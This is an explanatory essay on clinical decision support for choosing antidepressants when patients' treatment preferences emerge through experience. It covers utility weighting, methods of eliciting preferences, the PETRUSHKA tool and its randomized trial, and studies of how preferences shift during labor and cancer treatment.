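# Clinical decision support for patients whose treatment preferences emerge through experience

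## Treatment decisions that depend on what the patient cares about

A 35-year-old woman with depression has agreed with her doctor to start an antidepressant. Several drugs would be reasonable, and they differ in how often they cause nausea, weight gain, poor sleep or loss of sexual desire. The doctor asks which of these she most wants to avoid. She can answer for nausea because she had plenty of it in pregnancy. She can only guess about loss of sexual desire, which might turn out to be a minor nuisance or the reason she stops the tablets. She will not find out quickly. Guidelines recommend six to eight weeks on an antidepressant before changing or stopping it, as Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) note in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*.

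In many treatment decisions, the best option depends on how the patient weighs benefit against side effects, and she learns some of these preferences only by taking the treatment. Software that helps with such decisions usually collects her preferences at the start, when she knows least about them.

### Software, shared decisions and decision aids

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations for a specific care decision. It may run inside an electronic health record, a patient portal or a phone app. *Incorporating Patient Preferences in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a worked example about blood thinners, which people with an irregular heartbeat take to lower their risk of stroke. Before the visit, the patient reads about the drugs and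 enters her conditions and preferences in the portal, for instance that she wants a pill only once a day. The software sends the doctor a summary with guidance. The doctor and patient discuss it, and the doctor records the choice and any changes in her preferences. Some newer tools use generative AI. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, describe systems that could draw on health records, wearable devices and questionnaires about a patient's goals to suggest treatments for the patient and clinician to discuss.

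The conversation in the blood-thinner example is shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose a treatment together. The clinician contributes the evidence and the patient contributes her priorities, meaning the weights she gives to outcomes such as symptom relief, longer life or freedom from nausea. *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* credits Charles and colleagues with the standard framework, which requires at least two people, a two-way exchange of information, joint deliberation and agreement on a decision. The antidepressant patient has difficulty with the exchange of information. Her doctor can tell her how often a drug lowers libido, but she cannot say how much that would matter to her because she does not know. Guidance from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, partly allows for this. Under it, clinicians agree a date for reviewing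 the decision, tell patients that they can change their minds at any time, and record what the patient said was important.

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options and helps a patient work out what matters to her. Under NICE's definition, it does not advise her to choose one option over another. This should distinguish it from software that ranks treatments, though developers do not always keep to the distinction. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a review of trials, covers aids for 71 decisions, including surgery, cancer screening, genetic testing and long-term medication such as statins or insulin. Long-term medication gives a patient the most room to learn from experience and then choose again, because she can try it for a few weeks, which she cannot do with a joint replacement.

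### Decisions with no best option for everyone

Some treatment decisions depend little on what the patient cares about. *Shared decision-making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* describes a 60-year-old smoker with stable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) who takes no medicines. He should stop smoking and start treatment, and it would be absurd for him and his doctor to decide together that he should do neither. He can refuse, but the doctor has only one reasonable plan to offer.

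Researchers call a decision preference-sensitive when the right choice depends on the patient's priorities, but they disagree about which decisions qualify. *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making* applies the term where no scientific evidence shows one treatment to be superior. Read strictly, that definition is too narrow, because a drug can be clearly better at relieving symptoms and still be wrong for a patient who cannot tolerate its effect on her sleep. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* uses looser criteria, including unclear or conflicting evidence, a treatment with risks or side effects, and a treatment that affects quality of life more than length of life. One could even argue from that paper's reasoning that every decision qualifies, since a patient can always choose to do nothing.

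The choice of antidepressant depends both on how a patient's body responds and on what the patient wants from a drug. The economists Currie and MacLeod note that each patient responds differently to each drug and that no drug is best for all patients, so finding the best one "necessarily requires experimentation". They point out that patients therefore spend time on drugs that suit them badly. Dickstein (2018), in *Efficient Provision of Experience Goods*, classes antidepressants as experience goods, which are products whose quality a buyer learns only through use. Patients also differ in what they want from a drug. Two patients with the same relief and the same nausea can reasonably make opposite choices that no amount of data about their bodies would predict.

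### Benefit, tolerability and the weight between them

A small formula keeps those two reasons apart. Utility is a number that combines a treatment's outcomes according to the patient's priorities, so that she or a computer can rank the options. In its simplest form:

U = w × benefit + (1 − w) × tolerability

Benefit is how much good the treatment does this patient, from 0 for none to 1 for full relief. Tolerability is how well she bears the side effects, from 0 for unbearable to 1 for no trouble. Until she has taken the drug, its tolerability for her can only be an estimate based on other patients. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, is the priority she gives to benefit, and the remaining 1 − w goes to tolerability. At w = 1 she would accept any side effect for the stronger drug, and at w = 0 she would consider only how bearable the side effects are.

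Suppose hypothetical drug A scores 0.8 on benefit and 0.4 on tolerability, and drug B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A patient who weights benefit and tolerability equally (w = 0.5) should prefer B, which scores 0.70 overall to A's 0.60. The drugs tie at w = 2/3, and a patient who gives benefit more weight than that should prefer A.

The formula takes the patient's priorities as input and outputs her treatment preference, the drug she would choose. AHRQ uses "patient preferences" for both, and for things like how she wants to communicate with the clinic. Using one term is harmless in ordinary conversation, but the distinction matters here because her treatment preference can change while her priorities stay the same.

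Working tools use longer versions of the sum. PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool that Ostinelli and colleagues built, gives a third of the weight each to efficacy, acceptability (whether patients stay on the drug) and side effects. The patient's answers only divide the side-effect third among particular effects, such as nausea or sexual dysfunction. Any weighted sum also assumes that enough benefit can always make up for a bad side effect, which some patients would reject. It does not fit a person who would refuse a certain side effect however large the benefit, or one who finds two side effects together far worse than the sum of each alone.

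### Three reasons to want a different drug

Suppose the patient starts on drug B and after two months asks for A. At least three different things could have happened.

She may have learned how the drug affects her. Her doctor expected mild nausea, but she is sick every morning, and B's tolerability for her is 0.5 instead of 0.8. This is a discovery about tolerance. (She might equally have found that B does little for her mood, a fact of the same kind, which would lower the benefit term.)

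She may have learned how much she cares about feeling well. The side effects are what the doctor predicted, but two months of partial relief have convinced her that she would tolerate much worse ones to feel fully well. Her priorities have changed, and w has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

Or her health may have changed. The depression has deepened, and B, adequate for a milder illness, now offers a benefit of only 0.3.

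| What happened | Change in the formula | U of drug A | U of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | none | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| She learns her tolerance | B's tolerability falls to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Her priorities change | w rises to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Her health changes | B's benefit falls to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The right response depends on the cause, but her request does not reveal it because drug A overtakes drug B in every case. If she tolerates drug B worse than expected, the clinician should correct the estimate for that drug and keep her priorities as they are; a lower dose, or a third drug that causes less nausea, might serve her as well as drug A. If her priorities have changed, what she learned about drug B still holds, but the clinician should rank all the drugs again with the new weight, including those she turned down at the first visit. If her health has changed, she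 needs a medical reassessment first, because the predictions for every drug may be out of date. Her priorities may also have changed with her illness. *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England* makes that point and calls for research on how often clinicians should ask about preferences again.

If software wrongly treats one bad reaction as a sign that the patient dislikes side effects in general, it will rank strong drugs low for her from then on, including some she would have tolerated well.

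The causes are hard to tell apart even in conversation. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, distinguish between discovering a taste one already had, as when a person who dreads raw fish tries sushi and loves it, and acquiring a new taste through repeated exposure. They separate both from learning that an unpleasant activity brings a benefit. To identify this last case, they imagine a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. A coffee drinker who would press it wants the caffeine and has not come to like the coffee. Most patients who stay on a nauseating antidepressant would surely press the button, because they mind nausea as much as they ever did but have learned that the drug works. Habituation, the weakening of a response after frequent exposure, makes the causes even harder to separate. After a month, a patient's stomach may have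 settled, or the nausea may be as strong as before but bother her less. In either case, she would probably say that she is fine with it now.

Researchers use different methods to estimate each term of the formula. In a discrete choice experiment, people answer a survey by choosing repeatedly between hypothetical treatments. Researchers infer priorities from these choices, so they can estimate w before anyone takes the treatments. In a crossover trial, each participant takes every treatment in random order, which lets researchers compare benefit and side effects within the same person. An n-of-1 trial is a crossover trial in one patient, usually with repeated periods on each treatment, to guide that patient's care.

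### Whether preferences are found or made

A survey that estimates w takes for granted that there is a w to estimate. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Plott (1996) named one side the discovered preference hypothesis. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) describes it as the idea that people have stable tastes but may not know them until they learn them through experience. One of the three had assumed for years that she would dislike celeriac, then tried it and liked it. They separate learning about one's own tastes from learning about objective circumstances, a distinction close to the one between priorities and tolerance. Philosophers have a matching idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as preferences that are incomplete but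 "uniquely resolvable". A complete ranking may lie behind the apparent gap, and the person can reach it through observation or introspection.

However, people can stop discovering what they prefer. Trying something new usually means giving up something known, so people try only some of the available options. They correct their overestimates by trying those options, but they never try the options they underestimate, so those errors persist. Over time, the options a person has not tried should look worse to her than they are. If the antidepressant patient overestimates how much she would mind a loss of libido, she will avoid the drugs that could help her discover the mistake.

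By contrast, the psychologist Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. His main example is the preference reversal. Someone offered a likely but modest win and an unlikely but large one may choose the likely win, yet set a higher selling price on the large one. Choosing draws her attention to the probabilities, and pricing draws it to the sums of money. A stable ranking should be the same however one asks for it, a condition Slovic calls procedure invariance, but here the ranking changes with the question. He borrows an analogy about baseball umpires from Tversky and Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Simon and colleagues (2008) report a similar comparison from this literature, that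 preferences are more like architecture than archaeology, and add that people change their preferences while making a decision. Chapman and Gneezy describe acquired tastes, in which this process continues after the choice, over the weeks and months of living with it.

If patients discover priorities they already have, a decision tool should give more weight to an answer after two months on a drug than to one on the first day, because the later answer is better evidence. If patients instead construct their priorities, the later answer is not automatically truer, and the wording of the questions helps to produce it. Asking the patient to rank side effects could yield one value of w, and asking how much relief she would give up to avoid them could yield another. There would be no underlying value to show which was right.

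Both views may be right, but for different outcomes. The patient knows nausea well, so when the doctor asked about it, she was probably reporting a preference she already had. She seems more likely to have formed her preference about libido in response to the doctor's question.

If a patient's choices become consistent as she gains experience, that is weaker evidence that she has found what she prefers than it seems. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that choices in its model eventually stabilize but need not match the person's true preferences, because anyone who stops trying new things also stops learning. If a patient has been content on drug B for five years, her doctor can infer that B is tolerable, but very little about whether she would have been happier on A.

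## Asking for preferences once, before treatment

Fixed elicitation means asking for preferences once, usually before treatment, and using the answer unchanged afterwards. Asking at the start is practical because the doctor has to prescribe something that day, and the patient can probably guess better than the doctor how much she would mind losing her libido. Researchers have several ways of turning such guesses into numbers, and some require far more imagination from the patient than others.

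### Rating and ranking side effects

The simplest method is a rating scale. The patient marks how important it is to avoid each side effect, say from 0 to 10, and might give loss of libido a 9 and nausea a 4. She needs only a rough idea of each effect to do this. However, patients who feel equally strongly may give different scores, and a patient who dislikes side effects can give all of them a 9, so her doctor can't tell which she most wants to avoid. *Stated Preference Research in Otolaryngology*, a review of preference studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, favors ranking for reasons like these.

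A patient can rank side effects by putting them in order or by repeatedly picking the best and worst from short lists. She can no longer put everything at the top, but a plain ranking doesn't show how much more she minds one side effect than another. If she ranks loss of libido first and nausea second, she might dread both or hardly mind nausea at all. She can show the difference by dividing 100 points among the side effects, giving, for instance, 60 to loss of libido and 10 to nausea.

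All three methods assume that she can picture the side effects well enough to compare them. They also leave out how likely each side effect is. A 9 for loss of libido might mean that she would refuse a drug with a 5% risk of it, or that she would refuse only if the risk were 50%.

Decision aids often place these questions inside a values exercise, a structured task that helps a patient work out what matters to her. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. In some, the patient lists pros and cons and marks the ones that matter to her, which may produce no number. In others, she reads about several people who faced the same decision and picks the one she identifies with, which lets her draw a little on their experience. In multicriteria decision analysis, software combines her ratings with the predicted effects of each treatment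 and calculates which fits her best. The weighted sum of benefit and tolerability is a simple version of this method.

### Acceptable risks, gambles and lost years

Another family of methods varies one quantity until the patient changes her mind. The probability trade-off, also known as the threshold technique, varies risk. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for inherited metabolic diseases, respondents chose between two treatments, one with more benefit and more risk. Researchers then varied the risk until respondents changed their choice.

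Suppose the antidepressant patient is choosing between a stronger drug and a weaker one that spares her libido. She is asked whether she would take the stronger drug if 10 in 100 people lost their libido on it, then 20, 30 and 40. If she would accept 30 but not 40, the most risk she will accept for the extra benefit is about 35%. This answer is useful because it relates the side effect to the benefit, but it assumes that she has a feel for the difference between a 30% and a 40% risk, and for the side effect itself.

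In the standard gamble, a patient compares living the rest of her life with the side effect to a gamble with probability p of full health and probability 1 − p of immediate death. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference between the two. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so p is also the utility of living with the side effect. A patient who is indifferent at p = 0.98 would accept a 2% risk of death to be rid of the side effect.

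In a time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up to spend the rest in full health. If she expects to live another 40 years and would give up two of them, the utility is 38/40, or 0.95. The two methods can give different utilities because her answer to the gamble also depends on how she feels about risk, and her answer to the trade-off also depends on how she feels about years far in the future.

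Both ask her to imagine the side effect as permanent, although nausea often fades and she can stop the tablets. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes both methods as time-consuming, mentally demanding and prone to bias. They work especially badly for depression because the illness can change how much a person values staying alive. However, the methods are still used. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, a review, found five models that used the standard gamble and two that used discrete choice experiments.

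### Choosing between hypothetical treatments

In a discrete choice experiment, the patient picks one of two treatments on each screen. On the first screen, treatment 1 might offer a 60% chance of relief and a 30% chance of nausea, and treatment 2 a 50% chance of relief and a 10% chance of nausea. The percentages change on later screens, and the patient never has to state a number.

Researchers then look for the weights that best explain the whole series of choices. In a simple model, each treatment has a value

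V = a × (chance of relief) − b × (chance of nausea)

and the probability of choosing treatment 1 is 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)). Suppose the weights come out at a = 0.06 and b = 0.03 for each percentage point. Treatment 1 gains 0.6 from its ten extra points of relief and loses 0.6 from its 20 extra points of nausea. The values are equal, so the model predicts an even split. The ratio a/b is the useful result: one more percentage point of relief makes up for two more of nausea.

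The method assumes that people break treatments into features and trade one feature against another. It cannot calculate a trade-off ratio for a patient who always picks the drug that spares her libido, whatever else is on offer. A dozen answers from one person also leave a lot of uncertainty, so researchers often pool answers across many people. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a related method, gets more information from each person by tailoring the next question to her earlier answers. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) added it to a decision aid in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. Users' choices matched their values better, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted.

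The patient can read on the screen that 30 in 100 people lose their libido, but she has to imagine for herself what that would be like. The choice of method also matters. In studies that compared methods directly, Witteman and colleagues found that different exercises gave different results about which features mattered most, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences would predict.

### What decision aids achieve

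Even so, helping patients think before they choose does a lot of good. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, patients who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2), were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. The reviewers rate the evidence for all three findings as high-certainty.

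In the 21 trials that measured the outcome closest to preferences, people who used an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (relative risk 1.75, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers rate this evidence as moderate-certainty. Much of the gain may come from the information in the aids, since Witteman and colleagues found a smaller effect when they isolated the values exercise. Explicit exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by four percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis did best, though the reviewers warn that this may be partly circular. Software that shows patients which option fits their ratings will naturally lead more of them to choose that option.

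Checking whether a patient's choice matches her values has a further weakness for treatments that people learn about by taking them. Researchers usually compare the choice with the values she held when she made it. If she said that libido hardly mattered to her, chose a treatment on that basis, and discovered two months later that libido mattered a great deal, they would still count her decision as a success.

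A measure of regret is more likely to identify her. Across 22 trials with 3,707 participants, the Cochrane reviewers found high-certainty evidence that regret did not differ between decision aids and usual care. Some of those trials may have measured regret too early. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only a year after patients had acted on their decision. The Cochrane reviewers also call for more research on whether decision aids help people stay on the treatment they choose. An aid used during the consultation lengthens it by only about a minute and a half.

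### How PETRUSHKA gets from answers to three drugs

PETRUSHKA, the Oxford antidepressant tool, combines a patient's stated preferences with machine-learning predictions about her. Before she gives any preferences, it needs her age, sex, weight, symptoms, other illnesses and medicines, past use of antidepressants and any childhood maltreatment.

Ostinelli and colleagues built the predictions in two steps. Using English primary care records of 187,757 people on fluoxetine, they estimated how depressed a patient with given characteristics would be after eight weeks on that drug. Then, using individual data from about 40,000 people in 130 double-blind trials, they estimated how much better or worse the patient would do on each of 15 other antidepressants, and added that difference to the fluoxetine forecast. The fluoxetine forecast is off by an average of 4.56 points on a depression scale, which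 is a lot for one person. This affects the ranking less, because every drug's forecast starts from the same fluoxetine figure and an error there shifts them all together. They estimated the risks of dropping out and of 30 side effects in a similar way.

The patient then has the option of picking the side effects she most wants to avoid and ranking them by how troublesome she would find them. Her ranking determines how the side-effect third of the score is divided, which can change the order of the drugs.

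Two hypothetical drugs, C and D, both score 0.7 on efficacy and 0.7 on acceptability. C has little effect on libido (0.9) but makes people sleepy (0.3), and D is the reverse. A patient who puts three quarters of her side-effect weight on libido and a quarter on sleepiness gives C a side-effect score of 0.75 and D a score of 0.45. Averaging these with the other two scores gives C 0.72 and D 0.62 overall. If she reverses the weights, D gets 0.72 and C gets 0.62.

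Her influence is limited, though, because the developers set the equal thirds for the first version of the tool and she cannot change them. If D scored 0.9 on both efficacy and acceptability, its total would be 0.75 and it would rank above C, even though she cares mostly about libido. In terms of the earlier formula, PETRUSHKA records which side effects she minds but not w, the weight she gives to benefit. A patient who would put up with anything to feel well can therefore give the same answers as one who would rather stay a little depressed than lose her libido. Patients also cannot give weight to a side effect that is missing from the list. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the list leaves out emotional blunting, which matters to many patients.

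At the end, the patient and clinician see the three highest-ranked drugs. Up to five blue dots show how strongly the tool recommends each one, and numbers and bars show the predicted risk of the side effects the patient selected. The screen hides the drugs' names until she has picked one, presumably so that she judges them by their effects rather than their reputations. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports that the tool takes three minutes to use.

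### The trial in 520 adults

Andrea Cipriani and colleagues tested PETRUSHKA against usual care in a randomized trial, published in *JAMA* in March 2026. It included 520 eligible adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. In the usual-care group, clinicians chose the drug as they normally would. The main outcome was whether a patient had stopped the first drug by week 8 for any reason, including a switch to another drug. In the trial protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (2019), Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues had set a fall of ten percentage points as the smallest that would matter clinically.

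The fall was almost exactly that size. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* reports these results, in which the PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on depression scored from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 one on anxiety scored from 0 to 21:

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped first drug by week 8, any reason | 17% | 27% | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
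| Stopped first drug by week 8, adverse events | 9% | 16% | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Mean PHQ-9 score at week 24 | 7.1 | 9.2 | Difference −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
| Mean GAD-7 score at week 24 | 4.6 | 5.8 | Difference −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

A relative risk of 0.62 means that patients in the PETRUSHKA group were 38% less likely to stop, which the University of Oxford rounds to 40%. They were about 14% more likely to continue (83% did, compared with 73% in the comparison group). For every ten patients who used the tool, about one more was still on the first drug at week 8.

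This is the strongest evidence for asking about preferences at the start. The researchers chose the outcome in advance, tested the tool in ordinary clinics and found a benefit large enough to matter. Attempts to personalize antidepressants with genetic tests and brain scans have been much less successful. Gregory Simon, who wrote the accompanying editorial, calls the early research "decades of disappointment". Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) quotes him as saying that using patients' preferences adds little cost or delay.

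The trial gives good reason to think that PETRUSHKA keeps people on their first drug, but much less reason to think that it makes them less depressed. The groups' symptoms did not differ at week 8. By week 24 the PETRUSHKA group reported less depression and anxiety, but these patients knew that the tool had helped to choose their drug, which could have influenced their answers. Gratzer (2026), a psychiatrist, notes in his commentary that the depression comparison used 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those who entered the trial. Assessors who did not know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at week 8 or week 24, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026).

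Several commentaries add that the tool helped in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their first drug with the tool and 28% with usual care, but not in the Canadian psychiatric clinic. Simon suggests that psychiatrists already know the newer drugs well, or that their patients are more motivated. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference between the settings may not be real. Of the 493 patients in the main analysis, 460 were in primary care, which leaves 33 psychiatric patients, far too few to show whether the tool works in that clinic.

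### Better matching, or the act of being asked

The trial was open-label, so patients and clinicians knew who was using the tool. Cipriani told HCPLive that this design cannot separate the benefit of a better-matched drug from the benefit of being asked. A patient who helped choose her drug may feel more committed to it and put up with a few bad weeks, even if it suits her no better than any other.

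An older trial casts some doubt on the idea that being asked is enough. Researchers in Minnesota and Wisconsin gave primary care clinicians Depression Medication Choice, a set of cards that compare antidepressants on side effects such as weight gain and sexual dysfunction. The trial had 301 patients, whose clinicians either used the cards or provided usual care. The cards increased patients' knowledge and involvement but had no effect on whether they took the drugs or recovered. Like PETRUSHKA, the cards involve the patient, but they make no predictions about her. The comparison is only suggestive. The NHS's *Shared Decision Making for Antidepressants in Primary Care* reports that patients in the trial took their drugs unusually reliably, which left little room for improvement.

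In the PETRUSHKA trial, 52% of patients under usual care received sertraline, and citalopram and fluoxetine were the next most common drugs. In the tool's group, 81% received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If those three drugs are easier for most people to stay on, a leaflet telling family doctors to prescribe them more often might have achieved part of the same result without asking patients any questions.

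A factorial trial, which Cipriani mentions, could separate these explanations. Some patients would get only the tool's predictions, some would only be asked for their preferences, some would get both and some neither. He says the next study will be double-blind. Gratzer reports that the researchers had earlier ruled out a double-blind design as unethical because a sham tool would have recommended drugs at random. A sham tool could instead present the same questions but recommend the drugs that do best on average, regardless of the answers. This would be safe and would show how much the patient's own answers add.

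### Whether the tool asks again

Henry Winchester, a trial participant quoted by the University of Oxford, had previously had severe side effects from antidepressants, so he could rank some side effects from memory rather than guess. The trial excluded only people who had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks or had already tried two or more without success. It therefore included both people who had taken antidepressants and people who hadn't, and its published results do not show whether the tool worked better for those who had.

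The tool did not use what patients learned during the trial. They filled in questionnaires about side effects at intervals up to week 24, but according to the University of Oxford's *Participant Information Sheet* (2022), researchers would analyze the answers only at the end of the study, and the clinical team would not review them at set times. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), describes a single session with the tool, before the first prescription.

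Ostinelli and colleagues write that patients need PETRUSHKA "only once when starting a new antidepressant". A clinician could presumably run it again if the first drug fails, but the trial did not test this. Fifteen patients in the PETRUSHKA group had switched drugs by week 8. If they had used the tool again, they could have ranked the side effects differently, and their clinicians could have excluded the drug that had failed. But the model's inputs include only whether a patient has taken an antidepressant before, not how well she tolerated it.

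## What changes once treatment begins

To find out whether patients' preferences change with experience, researchers have to ask the same people before, during and after treatment. Few have done this, and most of those studied small groups. Some found large changes and others found almost none.

### Pain relief in labor

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, followed 18 women through childbirth and measured how much they wanted to avoid anesthesia. A month before the birth and in early labor, they generally preferred to avoid it. In active labor, avoiding pain became more important to them. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back toward avoiding anesthesia.

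A discount function describes how much less people care about something the further in the future it is. Suppose a woman rates the pain of labor as 10 and the drawbacks of anesthesia, which she would feel a day later, as 15, and she divides each by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Thirty days before labor, the pain counts as 10/31, or 0.32, and the drawbacks as 15/32, or 0.47, so she plans to refuse anesthesia. In labor, the pain counts as the full 10 and the drawbacks as 15/2, or 7.5, so she asks for it, even though her underlying ratings of 10 and 15 haven't changed.

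Psychologists offer another explanation, the hot-cold empathy gap. People who are calm underestimate how much pain or fear will affect what they want, and people in pain overestimate how long their present wishes will last. Either explanation fits what the 18 women did.

Ozdemir, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it right with discrete choice experiments*, tested whether better questions could narrow the gap. They surveyed 248 women on admission to hospital for childbirth, then checked their medical records. The women's direct answers about pain relief matched whether they had an epidural only 58% of the time. Predictions from a discrete choice experiment matched 60% to 71% of the time, depending on the statistical model. This rose to 76% or 77% when the predictions accounted for women who had first tried another form of pain relief that did not work.

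Some of that last improvement probably comes from knowing how the labor had gone, which nobody could know at admission. Still, the experiment had an advantage over the direct question because it let women choose in situations they did not expect to be in. A doctor could similarly ask the antidepressant patient whether she would continue treatment if the first month brought nausea and no relief.

### Why an answer might change

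Severe pain is an unusual influence on a decision. A patient taking a daily tablet could change her mind for several other reasons.

A patient may learn how well her body tolerates the drug, or she may adapt to its side effects. She may have predicted her feelings badly, so that a side effect her doctor described accurately is easier or harder to live with than she imagined. Or she may want to believe that she chose well, and so come to like the treatment she agreed to and think less of the alternatives. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance reduction. Some answers also vary for no particular reason, and a patient may start to use a rating scale differently even though her symptoms are the same.

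These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When answers should change | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| New information about her body | After she starts treatment | Her view of that drug, for better or worse |
| Poor forecasting of feelings | After she starts treatment | Her rating of a side effect, even if the description was accurate |
| Calm and distressed states | During pain or fear, and back again afterwards | Her wish for whatever brings relief |
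| Adaptation | Gradually, over weeks or months | Her rating of lasting side effects, for the better |
| Justifying a choice | Once she has decided, before the first dose | Her view of the chosen treatment rises and of the others falls |
| Random variation | At any time | Any answer, in either direction |

If researchers wait until a patient has agreed to treatment before asking about their preferences, they will miss any change that the decision itself produced.

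### Chemotherapy before the first dose

Jansen, Kievit and colleagues (2001), in *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, tried to separate the effect of experience from the wish to justify a decision. They interviewed 38 women shortly before, halfway through and a month after adjuvant chemotherapy, which follows surgery and lowers the chance that the cancer will return. They also interviewed 38 women who were not having it, at similar intervals.

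Each woman imagined that she had an 80% chance of staying cancer-free for five years without chemotherapy. The interviewer used a probability trade-off to find the smallest increase in that chance that would lead her to accept the side effects.

Women in the chemotherapy group would accept chemotherapy for a median gain of one percentage point at all three interviews. The median for untreated women was 12 points at the first interview and 15 at the next two, a rise that may have been due to chance (P = 0.10). On average, 39% of the chemotherapy group said they would accept it for no gain, compared with 8% of untreated women. About a third of untreated women would have refused it even for 20 points, the largest gain offered.

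The gap existed before anyone had taken the drugs, so taking them cannot have caused it. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the women had reconciled themselves to a decision already made. Some of the women's remarks also suggest other motives, which a patient can have without deceiving herself about the drug. One woman said, "At least, I have done everything I could," and others wanted to avoid regretting a refusal later.

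The groups might also have differed from the start. Doctors had followed a treatment protocol, so the women in the chemotherapy group were younger (42 on average, compared with 55) and more likely to have children at home (76%, compared with 39%). They had also all consented to chemotherapy, and their doctors had probably recommended it more strongly. The researchers found little link between age or children and the women's answers within each group, but with only 38 women in a group, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

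The steady median is also weaker evidence than it looks, because women who already accept chemotherapy for a gain of one point have almost no room to become more favorable. *Stability of Patients' Preferences for Chemotherapy* (Jansen, Kievit and colleagues, 2001) used measures that left more room for change. Before treatment, 43 women due to have chemotherapy rated a description of it 0.69 on average on a visual scale from 0 to 1, and 51 women not due to have it rated it 0.50. On a time trade-off, the averages were 0.88 and 0.50. Ratings in both groups stayed fairly stable over time. This makes it less likely that the first result came only from the choice of scale, although many of the same women probably took part in both studies.

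The best test of the justification theory would start before the treatment decision. Jansen, Otten and colleagues (2008) did this in *Stability of preferences with regard to adjuvant chemotherapy*. They first questioned breast and bowel cancer patients before surgery, when nobody knew who would need chemotherapy. Patients marked their preference on a nine-point scale. By the time the treatment plan was settled, the seven who were going to have chemotherapy had become more favorable to it (P = 0.06), and 38 who were not had become less favorable (P = 0.03). In 22 patients, going through chemotherapy had no detectable effect on preferences (P = 0.62).

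The timing fits the theory, although half of the result depends on seven people. But surgery also shows how far a cancer has spread. A woman who learns that it has not reached her lymph nodes has a good reason to want chemotherapy less, whether or not she feels a need to defend the plan. The study is good evidence that preferences change around the time of the decision, but weaker evidence that patients change them to feel better about it.

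The antidepressant patient's enthusiasm on the day she collects her prescription is therefore weak evidence about whether the drug will suit her. She might have been just as enthusiastic about a different drug if her doctor had recommended it.

### Treatment that turned out better than its description

A patient can also find treatment better than expected because someone described it badly. Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2000), in *Unstable Preferences*, designed a study that could detect this. They asked 55 women with breast cancer to rate a written description of radiotherapy before, during and after their own radiotherapy. Each time, the women also rated their own health over the past week and a description of chemotherapy, which none of them was due to have.

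On a time trade-off, the women rated the description of radiotherapy at 0.89 before treatment and their actual health during treatment at 0.92. The difference is small, but many earlier studies had also found that people rate poor health higher when they are living with it than when they imagine it.

The women's ratings of radiotherapy and chemotherapy stayed stable once treatment was under way. Their rating of radiotherapy should have risen if experience had taught them to see it differently, and both ratings should have risen if feeling worse had made other illnesses seem milder by comparison. During treatment, the women rated their own health above the description of radiotherapy. The most likely explanation is that the description made treatment sound worse than it was for them.

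The statistics do not fit this explanation perfectly. The time trade-off was the only method to show a clearly significant difference between forecast and experience, but it was also the only one of the three to show no significant difference between the description and the women's health during treatment. Of the 70 women who gave a first interview, 15 did not complete the study, mostly because of physical or psychological problems, so those who stayed may have had an easier time.

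If the explanation is right, the women had learned something about tolerability and left their priorities alone.

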